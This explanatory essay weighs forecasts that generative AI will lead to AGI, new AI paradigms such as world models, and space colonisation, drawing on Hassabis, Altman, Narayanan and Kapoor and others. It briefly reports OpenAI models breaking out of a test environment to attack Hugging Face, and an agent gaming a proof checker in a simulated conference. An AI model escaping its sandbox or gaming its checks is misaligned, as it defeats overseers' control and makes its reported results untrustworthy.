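# Will generative AI lead to space colonisation and to AI beyond language models, and how confident can anyone be?

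## What exactly is being predicted, and by whom?

Generative AI systems learn from large amounts of data to produce text, code, images, sound or actions. ChatGPT and its rivals are built around a large language model (LLM), a neural network that developers train first to predict the next piece of text and then, usually, to follow instructions, reason and act. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a great many numbers that are adjusted during training. Some people who build these systems, and some who study them, think the current products are an early phase of a much larger change. In the fullest version of the prediction, today's models lead to new kinds of AI, the new AI brings extremely fast scientific and industrial growth, and that growth takes people or machines into space.

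Most versions of the prediction involve one or both of two thresholds. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people, or large organisations of people, at nearly all such work. Neither has an agreed test. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, wants AGI to mean the full range of human cognitive abilities. He proposes training a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it derives general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (Kanchwala, *'It's Soon'*, 2026), a test very few skilled people would pass. He complained to TIME that others had watered down the definition, partly to raise money (Perrigo, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, 2025). So two people who both expect AGI by 2029 may expect different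 things.

### The statements

The best-known version is a remark Hassabis made to Wired in mid-2025. Burleigh (2025), in *Top Google exec says AI will rival humans in just 5 years*, quoted him as foreseeing an era in which "we travel to the stars and colonize the galaxy" and adding, "I think that will begin to happen in 2030." In the article's headline, this became a prediction that we will colonise the galaxy in 2030, without "begin" or the opening words of his sentence, "If that all happens". The order of the preceding sentences in NDTV's *Google DeepMind CEO predicts AI-powered humanity will colonise the galaxy starting 2030* suggests that "that all" means AGI curing terrible diseases, giving people much longer and healthier lives, and finding new sources of energy. Another condition, "If everything goes well", precedes all of this.

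These conditions are demanding. At about the same time, Hassabis put the chance of AGI within five to ten years at 50 percent, according to Futurism's *Galaxy Brain*, so by his own estimate the first condition had only an even chance of being met by 2035.

It is also unclear whether he expected the era of flourishing or the journeys themselves to begin in 2030. His TIME interview from April 2025 suggests that he was not giving a launch schedule. In it, he offered people "traveling the stars" as the optimistic view of the world in ten years' time. He later described a route in which AI helps make energy almost free, cheap energy is used to split seawater into hydrogen and oxygen for rocket fuel, and cheap fuel makes it possible to mine asteroids. He said the infrastructure for that would take decades. Asteroids are far closer than stars, so the two answers are inconsistent as a timetable,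 and the line about the galaxy makes more sense as a picture of abundance.

His predicted date for AGI has since moved earlier, while his date for a golden era has, if anything, moved later, though being in an era is a stronger claim than seeing one begin. *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in February 2026 he expected a "new golden era of discovery" in 10 to 15 years, and describes travel to the stars as something it would eventually allow. By October he expected AGI in two to three years, or around 2028 or 2029. That leaves roughly a decade between AGI and the golden era, and most of the physical work would have to happen during or after that decade.

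Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, predicted in his September 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age" that triumphs such as fixing the climate, establishing a space colony and discovering all of physics "will eventually become commonplace". He gave no date for the colony, but he thought superintelligence possible in "a few thousand days". Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*, calculated that 2,000 days is about five and a half years and 5,000 is just under 14. Counted from the essay, that range runs from early 2030 to mid-2038.

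Altman's *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay of June 2025, comes closer to giving a date for space colonisation. Wondering what people will have discovered by 2035, he wrote that "maybe" the world would go from solving high-energy physics one year to beginning space colonisation the next. Fortune also reported him saying that a student graduating in 2035 could very well be leaving on a mission to explore the solar system. He hedged both predictions, and the second is about exploration, which is a much smaller step than colonisation.

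Ajeya Cotra, who researches and forecasts the course of AI, makes the boldest claim about speed. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (Epoch AI, 2026) quotes her description of a vast population of superhuman AI agents that invent things far faster than people could, including their own more powerful successors. "A year or two into this process", she writes, they will likely have developed technologies such as near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology, machinery that builds things molecule by molecule. That period begins whenever AI takes over research, and it covers only invention. Building and sending a fleet would come afterwards, and even at close to the speed of light, reaching the nearest star would take more than four years. She sounds more guarded when she names a calendar date. *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan* (80000_Hours,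 2026) quotes her as seeing "a pretty good chance" that by 2050 the world will differ from today's as much as today's differs from that of hunter-gatherers.

Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, disagreed with the others in June 2026 about who would colonise space. He expects machines to do it, and thinks people may not want to.

Hassabis and Altman both run businesses that need a great deal of money, and critics suspect that this influences their predictions. Axios' *Shield your eyes*, a guide to the industry's utopian manifestos, ends by suggesting that an industry in need of hundreds of billions of dollars may have no choice but to promise paradise. A writer for Ars Technica, in *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026), finds that many of Altman's statements read like "pitches". The suspicion is reasonable, and it is a good reason to give little weight to a claim just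 because a chief executive believes it, but it doesn't help in judging whether the mechanism would work. The experts whom Axios contrasts with the manifesto writers disagree more substantially. They regard AI as the latest in a series of normal technologies, like the personal computer and the smartphone, which changed a lot while life went on.

### Three things called space colonisation

Ball's version shows how broad the phrase "space colonisation" is. It can mean space industry, which is production or computing done off Earth, whether or not people live there. Hassabis's asteroid mines would count as space industry, and so would orbital data centres (satellites that run AI chips on solar power).

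Space colonisation can mean permanent human settlement off Earth, in communities that could eventually support themselves. This is the usual sense in philosophy. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, defines the term as creating self-sustaining space colonies, eventually including some beyond the solar system. A base that would always depend on supplies from Earth does not meet this definition.

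Space colonisation can also mean machine expansion, the spread of robots and AI through the solar system or to other stars, whether or not people follow. The standard example is a self-replicating probe, which Epoch AI describes as a machine that lands in a new star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and launches them onward at a large fraction of the speed of light.

The three outcomes have different requirements, so evidence for one carries over poorly to the others. An asteroid mine needs customers, while a settlement needs air, food, medicine and people willing to raise children there. A probe needs none of these and can travel for centuries, but somebody has to build a machine that can reproduce itself unaided, a hard problem that a mining company could avoid by shipping spare parts. A profitable data centre in orbit would give almost no reason to think that a town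 on Mars could survive.

Altman's "space colony" sounds like human settlement, and Hassabis's "we" also seems to mean people. Cotra's spacecraft may or may not carry people. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, forecasts two of the outcomes together. According to Fortune's summary, he expects that by 2045 millions of people will be living in space, while robots commute to the Moon on our behalf.

### The chain of steps

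For generative AI to lead to any of these outcomes in the way its advocates describe, five things have to hold.

1. AI keeps improving, perhaps through new methods. Altman considers the least likely part of the work already done. Hassabis, in his TIME interview two months earlier, thought that existing AI still lacked the ability to generate hypotheses worth testing.

2. AI speeds up research, above all research on AI. If each improvement makes the next one come sooner, the result could be an intelligence explosion: rapidly accelerating AI progress, with AI doing the research that improves AI.

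3. AI and robots multiply physical production. In Altman's sketch, people make the first million humanoid robots the old-fashioned way. Those robots then dig and refine minerals, drive trucks and run factories to make more robots, which build more chip plants and data centres. Rapidly accelerating growth of this kind is called an industrial explosion.

4. Expansion off Earth is feasible, both physically and at a price somebody can pay. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, whose work Epoch AI recounts, started from a probe design of the 1980s and a procedure for taking planets apart. They argued that within decades humanity could launch a project to colonise the whole reachable universe.

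5. Someone chooses to do it, and nothing stops them. The political theorist Daniel Deudney, whose case Centauri Dreams summarises, rejects the promise of a permanent frontier with almost unlimited resources and thinks expansion a mistake. War, regulation or plain lack of interest could also end the matter here. The one who chooses need not be human, if people lose control of AI systems that have uses of their own for the material of the solar system.

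The whole chain can't be more likely than its least likely step, and some steps have been studied much more than others. Epoch AI splits Cotra's argument in two. The first part is that AI would improve enormously once it did all AI research, which Epoch's researchers, who have studied the question empirically, find quite plausible. The second is that a large enough workforce of such AIs could build the science-fiction technologies within a couple of years. They find that almost nobody has tried to estimate how hard any particular technology is, so "a year or two" rests mainly on a general sense that great intelligence produces fast results.

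Some authors roughly calculate how much AI could shorten the research needed. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The future will be weirder than that*, assumes that another 500 years of ordinary research would surely produce self-replicating probes, so AI working 100 times faster would need about five years. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues for a smaller speedup, a century of technological progress in a decade, which would reduce the same 500 years of research to 50.

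Both calculations depend on how much of the work speeds up. Suppose a tenth of those 500 years goes on building things, running experiments and waiting for test flights to come back, which no amount of thinking can speed up. Those 50 years remain, while the other 450, at 100 times the speed, shrink to four and a half. The total is then 54 and a half years, about eleven times the essay's figure, even though the AI is just as capable. The tenth is an invented number, but any forecast with a date depends heavily on the real fraction, which will differ between developing a better algorithm and building a starship.

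Space could also be developed without this chain. Communications satellites are already a space industry, and they didn't depend on an intelligence explosion. Even if step 3 failed and robots stayed expensive and clumsy, a rich government could still pay for a settlement.

### Ever, by when, and because of what

"Will it ever happen?" and "will it happen by 2035?" call for different evidence. Arguments like Armstrong and Sandberg's bear on the first. Epoch AI makes the same point about engineering studies in general, that showing a plausible path to a technology, given enough resources, is easier than saying when it will exist. Someone can accept such a study in full and still think 2035 absurd. If 2030 passes with nobody on the way to the stars, Hassabis will have been wrong about the date, but Altman's "eventually" could still be right.

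A forecast with no deadline can't fail by a given date, so nobody can score it. Forecasters judge themselves partly by calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. Of the events a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70 percent likely, about 70 percent happen. Calibration can be measured only for claims with a date, a probability and a clear test, and hardly any of the statements above has all three.

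The word "singularity" has no clear test, so people can disagree about whether it has happened. It usually means the point at which machine intelligence overtakes humanity and progress becomes impossible to predict. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes Altman telling a podcast in July 2026, "We are now, like, in the singularity." The week before, OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, was unpersuaded because the models were still working on a task that people had set, and OpenAI could still shut them down. He would want to see AI choosing its own goals and sustaining itself. Altman has in mind a gradual change that begins while daily life still looks normal, so, as Quiroz-Gutierrez points out, each new ability can count as another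 sign that it has arrived. "Beginning to colonise the galaxy" also lacks a clear test. A crewed Moon base or a single probe might count, or the phrase might require a second inhabited star system.

It also matters whether AI contributes to the expansion or causes it. Bezos has a rocket company, and Elon Musk was giving dates for reaching Mars long before ChatGPT existed. If people settle Mars in ships that engineers designed with AI's help, AI will have contributed, much as computers contributed to the Apollo landings. It will have caused the settlement if, without it, the settlers would not have gone or would have gone much later. Cotra's claim is causal, since AIs invent her spacecraft faster than people could. A causal claim requires step 2, and in most versions step 3, while the claim that AI will contribute requires neither and is therefore much easier to satisfy and much less interesting.

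The claim that AI will cause space colonisation is broader than the claim that generative AI will. The system that designs a starship might share almost nothing with a language model. Generative AI would then have led to that system only indirectly, by supplying methods, money or research labour for its development.

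## Why think generative AI is an early phase and not the finished technology?

The argument that a much larger change is still to come is older than the computer. Henry Adams, an American historian, saw coal output doubling at a steady rate, and in 1904 he extended the pattern to all technology as a "Law of Acceleration". By 1909 he had applied the law to thought itself and concluded that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, count him as an overlooked forerunner of today's predictions. His prediction failed, and the coal figures could not have justified it, because something that doubles at regular intervals grows enormous but never becomes infinite. To reach infinity by a particular date, each doubling would have to take less time than the one before.

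Generative AI might be an early phase because AI could come to design better AI. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, described this possibility in a 1965 passage quoted in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines, and Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. People now call this loop recursive self-improvement.

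Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. Suppose the first machine raises AI's ability by half of its starting level, the second by a quarter of that level, the third by an eighth, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good requires, yet ability never reaches twice its starting level. An explosion needs gains that don't shrink so fast. Whether gains shrink that fast depends on how AI research works in practice, which evaluators have only recently begun to measure.

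In 1983, Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, called a technological singularity inevitable but conceded that the process behind it "cannot yet be predicted". Ten years later, in a paper for NASA, he named three drivers: steadily accelerating technology, an intelligence explosion, and competition, since whoever built superintelligence first would gain so much that people would do anything to be first. Competition gives people a reason to keep trying, but it doesn't make superintelligence possible. According to Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Vinge expected the singularity between 2005 and 2030, a period that has not yet ended.

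The inventor Ray Kurzweil's version of the argument applies most directly to generative AI, because it allows for language models to level off. He accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up, then flattens at a ceiling. But he argues that each technology builds on the ones before it and that the next curve is steeper, so the whole series keeps growing exponentially. He calls this the law of accelerating returns and models it on Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. On this view, generative AI is one curve in the series, and a plateau would only mean that a successor was due.

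Kurzweil traces the pattern from the Big Bang through the first chemistry, life, brains and tools to a merger of human and machine intelligence, which he expects in the mid-2040s. He writes that intelligence will then spread out from Earth and "saturate" the universe, rearranging matter and energy into the best form for computing. In his account, expansion into space continues the same pattern and has no separate step at which the cost of rockets or a lack of interest could stop it.

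But the law doesn't guarantee that the next curve will arrive on time, and there is evidence that new curves are taking more research effort to produce. Fisher and Severini cite work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that research productivity may be halving about every 13 years. At that rate, research effort has to double every 13 years to keep progress steady, which means 32 times the effort after 65 years. No country can keep increasing its number of human researchers that fast. AI might supply the effort instead, which is why so much of the modern argument depends on automating research.

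### Why early data can't settle it

The standard S-curve is the logistic function:

$$x(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-r(t - t_0)}}$$

Here $K$ is the ceiling, $r$ is the early growth rate, and $t_0$ is the date when the technology reaches half its ceiling. At level $x$, the technology's proportional growth rate is $r(1 - x/K)$, so at 5 percent of its ceiling it grows only 5 percent more slowly than it would with no ceiling.

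Take two technologies that both start at 1 and at first roughly double every year ($r = \ln 2$, or about 0.69). One has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of 1,000.

| Year | Ceiling 100 | Ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| 4 | 13.9 | 15.8 |
| 5 | 24.4 | 31.0 |
| 7 | 56.4 | 113.6 |
| 10 | 91.2 | 506.2 |

After three years, the two curves differ by about 6 percent. By year seven, the lower curve has visibly bent, and the higher one is twice as high.

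Forecasting is harder in practice than the table suggests, because nobody knows the growth rate in advance. If the lower curve starts out multiplying by 2.07 a year instead of 2, the two curves stay within 5 percent of each other for the first four years, a difference that ordinary measurement error would hide. At year seven, the lower curve is at about 62 and the upper one at about 114.

AI's progress in mathematics has followed a steep curve of this kind. Three years after OpenAI described its models as good at grade-school maths, they solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, objects to projecting that trend forward because learning more gets harder the more one knows. He may be right that progress will slow, but we can't tell from the rise so far at what level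 that will happen. Test scores help even less, because they stop at 100 percent even if the system keeps improving.

Sceptics also misjudge where growth will level off. Theodore Modis, who has fitted S-curves to many trends, supplied much of the data behind Kurzweil's best-known book and thinks it shows the middle of an S-curve. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about when the curves level off. In 2005 Modis fitted a curve to internet adoption and expected it to settle at around 72 percent, though he offered the figure as notional. Fisher and Severini put American use at about 92 percent and still rising.

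### Who has to prove what

If the data don't show how far generative AI can improve, the two sides must disagree for some other reason. Fisher and Severini, of Georgetown University, think it is mostly that they hold different beliefs about history and how technology changes. They call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists" and people who doubt it "skeptics".

Each camp has a strong and a weak form. Strong transformationalists, such as Kurzweil, hold that the transformation is inevitable. Weak ones think it is likely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, said it depended on current trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible, and considered both probable but not guaranteed. Weak skeptics, such as Modis, are willing to forecast the distant future but dispute which curve to use. Strong skeptics doubt that such forecasts mean much. The economist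 Daron Acemoglu, for example, refused to estimate AI's effects more than ten years out. The same person can make both strong and weak claims. Sam Altman called the coming future "unstoppable" in 2021, but he qualified his line about space colonisation by 2035 with a "maybe".

Three questions separate the camps:

- Can intelligence exist outside biology, and could anyone tell if it did?
- Over what span of time is it reasonable to look for trends and make predictions?
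- Will innovations outrun the bottlenecks that hold them back? If they do, the result is something like a singularity. If bottlenecks win, technology stagnates, and if the two keep pace, growth stays steady.

Fisher and Severini conclude that transformationalists must argue for a great deal. To believe that AGI is near, they say, one must defend non-biological intelligence, a historical process that stays much the same over the long run, and continued exponential progress. The strongest version of the view requires certainty about all three, which they liken to faith.

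This objection is correct against the strong version of the claim, because nobody can be certain of a conclusion that depends on several uncertain premises. But the burden of proof comes from claiming certainty, and a skeptic who is equally certain of the opposite takes on just as much of it. The philosopher John Searle's arguments against machine intelligence are at least as contested as Kurzweil's law. They also matter less here than they seem to, because a machine with no real understanding could still design a rocket engine.

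The list of premises is longer than weak transformationalists need. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. In November, he said in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that he now expected it by 2030. His reason, in the passages that Smith quotes, is that AI research resembles mathematics, in that researchers can check the answers, AI can practise thousands of times, and persistence finds a lot that people have missed. This argument doesn't depend on a law of history or on exponential growth in technology generally. It does assume that AI research is as checkable as mathematics, which could well be false, but that is a much narrower claim to defend, and people can test it.

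In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a discussion that Patel hosted, two prominent forecasters estimated the chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil put it at around 20 percent, and Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent. Both have to defend their estimates, but so does anyone who dismisses the idea, and an estimate close to zero is hard to justify while the technology is at an early stage.

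### AI as normal technology

The most developed alternative is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. They call even technologies as important as electricity and the internet "normal". They expect AI to become far more advanced than it is now, so they also regard today's systems as an early phase. But they reject the sudden jump and the picture of AI as something like a separate species, and they expect the large economic effects to take decades.

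Their mechanism starts with invention, meaning new methods such as language models. Innovation turns these methods into products, which people and organisations then have to adopt. In his July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) divides this last stage into early adoption, as when programmers learn to work with coding agents, and adaptation, when firms, jobs and laws change to suit the technology. He says adaptation has hardly begun, even in software.

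He compares this to the electrification of factories. Older factories had one huge steam engine, which drove every machine through gears and belts. Owners first swapped the engine for an electric generator and gained little. The large gains came when they realised they could send power wherever they needed it, and rearranged the whole building around the assembly line. The change took 40 years and also meant new labour laws and new ways of training, hiring and firing workers.

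Narayanan sees similar obstacles to AI. One is reliability. An agent that succeeds on 70 percent of tasks is useful if it handles the same 70 percent every time, but often isn't if it might fail unpredictably on any of them. Across about two years of model releases, his team found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Another obstacle is that AI often speeds up a part of the job that wasn't slowing it down. He estimates that coding and debugging were perhaps a third of software engineering, so making them instantaneous would make the whole job only one and a half times as fast. Some delays also happen outside the computer. A clinical trial, for example, can need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years.

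The comparison with electricity has the weak point Good identified. Unlike electricity, AI may be able to design a better generator and plan the new factory. An AI laboratory can also use a new model for its own research without waiting for hospitals or law firms to reorganise. So the account is much stronger on how fast AI could change industry, or build anything in space, than on how fast AI could improve AI.

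Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of imminent superintelligence, made recursive self-improvement central to his reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology*. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor answered that better technical design can't remove bottlenecks outside the system. But they admitted in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that it is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved. Another reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, attributes the essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true. That may be so, but it has no bearing on whether recursive self-improvement would work, and neither does the charge that chief executives are making sales pitches.

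Narayanan and Kapoor have since spent much of 2026 on this weak point. In the July keynote, Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until" a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement arrives. He also pointed out that "recursive self-improvement" covers very different things. At one extreme, a model generates many small changes to its own design and keeps those that work, which he considers little more than automated tuning. At the other, AI replaces the creativity of the field's hundreds of thousands of researchers worldwide.

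In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) report a test of how close the ambitious version is. Their team gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The original authors then judged the agents' two papers and rejected both. The agents did all the engineering unaided, but they dropped promising ideas because of poor data and responded to criticism by adding caveats. Two papers is a tiny sample, the judges knew that AI had written the papers, and the team acknowledges that its own well-known position could have influenced the work. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, according to R&D World, and Anthropic has since released stronger models.

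In September Narayanan said he expects no sudden break even if AI can do every task that people know how to specify, because people would still do the vital work that falls between those tasks and that nobody can write down. But he identified fully closed-loop self-improvement as the point where human control could fail, and called it a better target for regulation than superintelligence.

None of this rules out machines spreading through the galaxy. The two authors write "We do not know" about what follows the world they describe, and they compare guessing with predicting computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Their account gives good reason to doubt a date like 2030, but almost no reason to doubt Altman's "eventually", which sets no date.

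AI could also improve very fast while remaining the same kind of technology. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects models to become superhuman within a few years at engineering the large computer systems that AI runs on. He thinks this would make experiments far easier without making the models "dramatically different in nature".

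## What could come after large language models?

Lambert expects models to become superhuman at engineering while remaining the same kind of technology. Whether he is right will depend partly on what counts as a different kind, and AI researchers use at least four criteria. A system might go beyond large language models by having a new architecture, meaning a different layout of the neural network. It might learn from something other than predicting text. It might have a body and act in the physical world. Or it might combine a language model with other components to do what the model cannot do alone.

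On the last definition, AI has already gone beyond LLMs. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes how developers now build a leading model. The first stage is still text prediction by a transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models. Later stages include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Over the past year, these later stages have begun to use as much computing as the first, or more. Once the model is in use, developers give it time to reason, a way to look things up, and tools such as a code interpreter, and they sometimes run many copies as a team. The first ChatGPT, in 2022, had no tools and answered straight away.

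| | New architecture | Learns from more than predicting text | Acts in the physical world | Language model is only a part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ChatGPT (2022) | No | A little | No | No |
| Leading agents of 2026 | No | Yes | Rarely | Yes |
| Robot model built on a language model | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| World model that steers a robot | Usually not | Yes | Yes | Often has none |

A stricter test of whether a system goes beyond language models is to remove its language model and see how much still works. A 2026 research agent fails, because its tools do nothing without the model, so it is still an LLM system however much its makers have added. A robot that plans with a separately trained world model passes. The stricter test matters for the claim that LLMs are a dead end, because that claim implies that researchers will have to replace language models, not just add parts to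 them.

Genewein and colleagues similarly distinguish evolutions of today's methods, such as better memory, from paradigm shifts, such as a completely new architecture or training procedure. They list world models under both, so the boundary is unclear even to researchers in the field.

### World models

A world model predicts the consequences of actions. It can use a robot's camera images to predict what the cameras would show after a possible movement, so the robot can compare plans before moving.

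Yann LeCun, who received the 2018 Turing Award, is the best-known backer of this approach. He left Meta after 12 years as its chief AI scientist and raised a reported $1 billion for a new company, AMI Labs, according to Dina (2026) in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. He argues that LLMs don't reliably understand physical laws or predict the results of actions, according to the summary by Nam (2026) in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*. Language is unusually easy to predict because the next word comes from a fixed list, so a model can give every candidate a probability. There is no such list for the next second of video, and most of the detail in it, like the movement of each leaf on a tree, is both unpredictable and useless.

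LeCun's solution is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which ignores most of that detail. It compresses each image into a set of numbers, called features, and predicts only the features. The largest version so far comes from his former employer. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on recordings from 12 kinds of robot. It works like this:

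1. An encoder turns the current camera images into features.
2. A predictor takes those features and a proposed movement, and outputs the features one step later. Feeding its output back in gives predictions several steps ahead.
3. A person supplies a picture of the goal, such as a cup in its new place, and the encoder turns that into features $z_g$.
4. The system looks for the sequence of $H$ movements $a$ whose predicted result $\hat{z}_{t+H}(a)$ comes closest to the goal:

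$$a^\star = \arg\min_a \lVert \hat{z}_{t+H}(a) - z_g \rVert_1$$

It does this by trying many random sequences, keeping the best, and sampling again near those. Planning starts afresh at every time step.

Larger RoboJEPA models did better, while those with fewer than 2 billion parameters often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object. Prediction error fell as training compute $C$ increased, following the curve $L(C) = A C^{\alpha - \gamma \ln C} + E$, where $E$ is the error that no amount of compute would remove. LLM developers have relied on curves of this general type for years, and RoboJEPA's predictor is a transformer, as most LLMs are. The most prominent alternative to LLMs therefore changes what the network predicts but keeps much of the rest of the method.

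Google DeepMind's Genie generates the pictures themselves. Genie 3, announced in August 2025, turns a written description into a scene that a user can move through at 24 frames a second and that stays consistent for a few minutes. DeepMind wants to train other AI systems in such worlds, which suit practice better than real-time decisions because planning with generated pixels is slow. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a review of the field, reports that it took about four minutes to plan each action this way, compared with about 16 seconds for *V-JEPA 2*, a 2025 forerunner of RoboJEPA. Both are too slow for tasks that need quick reactions.

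LeCun also argues from the amount of data a child sees. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the eyes take in roughly 2 megabytes a second. That comes to about $10^{14}$ bytes, as much as all the text used to train a large LLM. But the comparison also counts against his own programme. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) was trained on more than a million hours of video, some sixty times the child's total, and could pick things up and put them down. The child's advantage over the machine therefore isn't hours of looking. One obvious difference is that the child can touch things, drop them and try again.

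### Learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue that a system trained to imitate people will struggle to discover what no person knows. They want agents that learn over one long stream of activity instead of many short conversations, and that are rewarded according to measured results instead of a person's opinion of the answer. For instance, a health agent's reward could be based on the user's heart rate and hours of sleep.

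Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics. It started from about 100,000 human-written formal proofs, then produced 100 million more by trial and error, using a proof checker to identify which attempts worked. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), Silver and colleagues at DeepMind later let a program find the learning rule as well. On a standard set of Atari games, that rule beat those designed by people.

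Developers have since applied much of this programme to language models, and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is now a large part of training. But agents do not yet learn from a long stream of experience, and good rewards are hard to write. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference in which AI agents had to prove harder and harder conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic checker that let it swap a problem for a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Several other agents denounced the cheating and organised a boycott, but they could not stop it. A reward for running a factory well will be much easier to cheat than a proof checker.

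### Continual learning

An LLM's training ends before the public uses it, and its parameters stay fixed from then on. It can use new information only while that information remains in the text it is processing or in notes it can look up later. Continual learning would let the parameters keep changing. The obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material tends to damage old knowledge because the same parameters store both.

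Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT tried a way round this in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025). Their model read a passage, wrote its own study notes and trained itself on them, and reinforcement learning favoured notes that led to better answers. The model then answered 47 percent of questions about the passage correctly without seeing it again, compared with about 33 percent when it had trained on the passage alone. But as it worked through more passages, it got worse at answering questions about earlier ones.

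Whether current systems already learn continually also depends on the definition. Genewein and colleagues point out that some people use "continual learning" for any build-up of reusable notes, tools and documents, which agents can already produce. Notes work well for facts and procedures, but they seem a poor substitute for skills such as cycling, so this limitation probably matters more for robots than for office work.

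### Robot models

The most common robot models are still built on language models. Developers of a vision-language-action model start with a network already trained on text and images, which connects the word "cup" with pictures of cups. They then use recordings of people steering robots by remote control to train the network to output the movements that went with each image and instruction. The trained model takes in the latest camera image and an instruction such as "put the plate in the sink", outputs a short burst of movement, then repeats with a new image.

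Google DeepMind and the start-up Physical Intelligence are among the main backers. In April 2025 Physical Intelligence showed its π0.5 model tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. That November it let a successor practise while people stepped in to correct mistakes, which Silver and Sutton would call learning from experience. On some of the hardest tasks, this practice more than doubled the work done per hour.

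Data is the main shortage. Zholus and colleagues pooled 23 public collections and got 6,692 hours of recorded robot action, little more than three years of one person's full-time work. Companies are now building equipment to collect more. Meta's Tactus glove, which Clark (2026) describes in *Import AI 480*, records fingertip force and hand position, which cameras miss when an object hides the fingers.

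The candidates are also merging. The system in *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) learns to predict the future and choose movements in a single stage of training. JEPA-WAM, a related system the paper cites, starts its world predictor from Qwen, a Chinese language model. Even with the stricter test, it would be hard to say whether a robot running on JEPA-WAM had gone beyond LLMs.

### Four routes to superintelligence

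A new paradigm is only one of the routes from AGI to superintelligence that Genewein and colleagues describe. They think several could operate at once and speed each other up.

Scaling means using more computing, bigger models and more data. One estimate multiplies three yearly trends, 1.5 times more computing per dollar, 2.5 times more spending and 3 times more efficient algorithms, and rounds the result down to tenfold growth in effective computing a year. Ten years of that would be a factor of 10 billion, enough in principle to run 10 billion copies of an AI system for every copy running today, which is more than the number of people alive. It is uncertain how much this growth would improve AI's abilities. If each equal gain in ability needs ten times the computing, progress will be merely steady. High-quality text may also run out this decade, though models can generate some of their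 own training data.

Paradigm shifts might bring networks that need far less data or energy, or that learn by reinforcement from the start. The report calls predicting such shifts "near impossible", which is honest but gives forecasters little to use.

Recursive improvement could explode, fizzle out or do anything in between.

A group of AI agents could be superintelligent even if no member was, just as a research institute can solve problems that no single scientist could. AI agents can exchange information much faster than office workers, so a large group could need fewer layers of management. But human groups gain a lot from members knowing different things, and today's AI teams mostly consist of the same model with different instructions. Genewein and colleagues leave open how much such a group gains beyond what it gains from working in parallel.

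Their best reason for thinking a new paradigm may be necessary is what they call the abstraction barrier. Current models learn from concepts that people have already extracted from the world, and may be unable to form new ones from raw observation. They find it highly improbable that a model trained only on science from before Newton could reason its way to general relativity. Hassabis's proposed test, which sets the training cutoff at 1911, is much easier because Einstein had already published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration are equivalent. If the barrier is real, a superintelligence would have to do experiments, and its progress would slow to the speed of those experiments.

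### Are LLMs a dead end?

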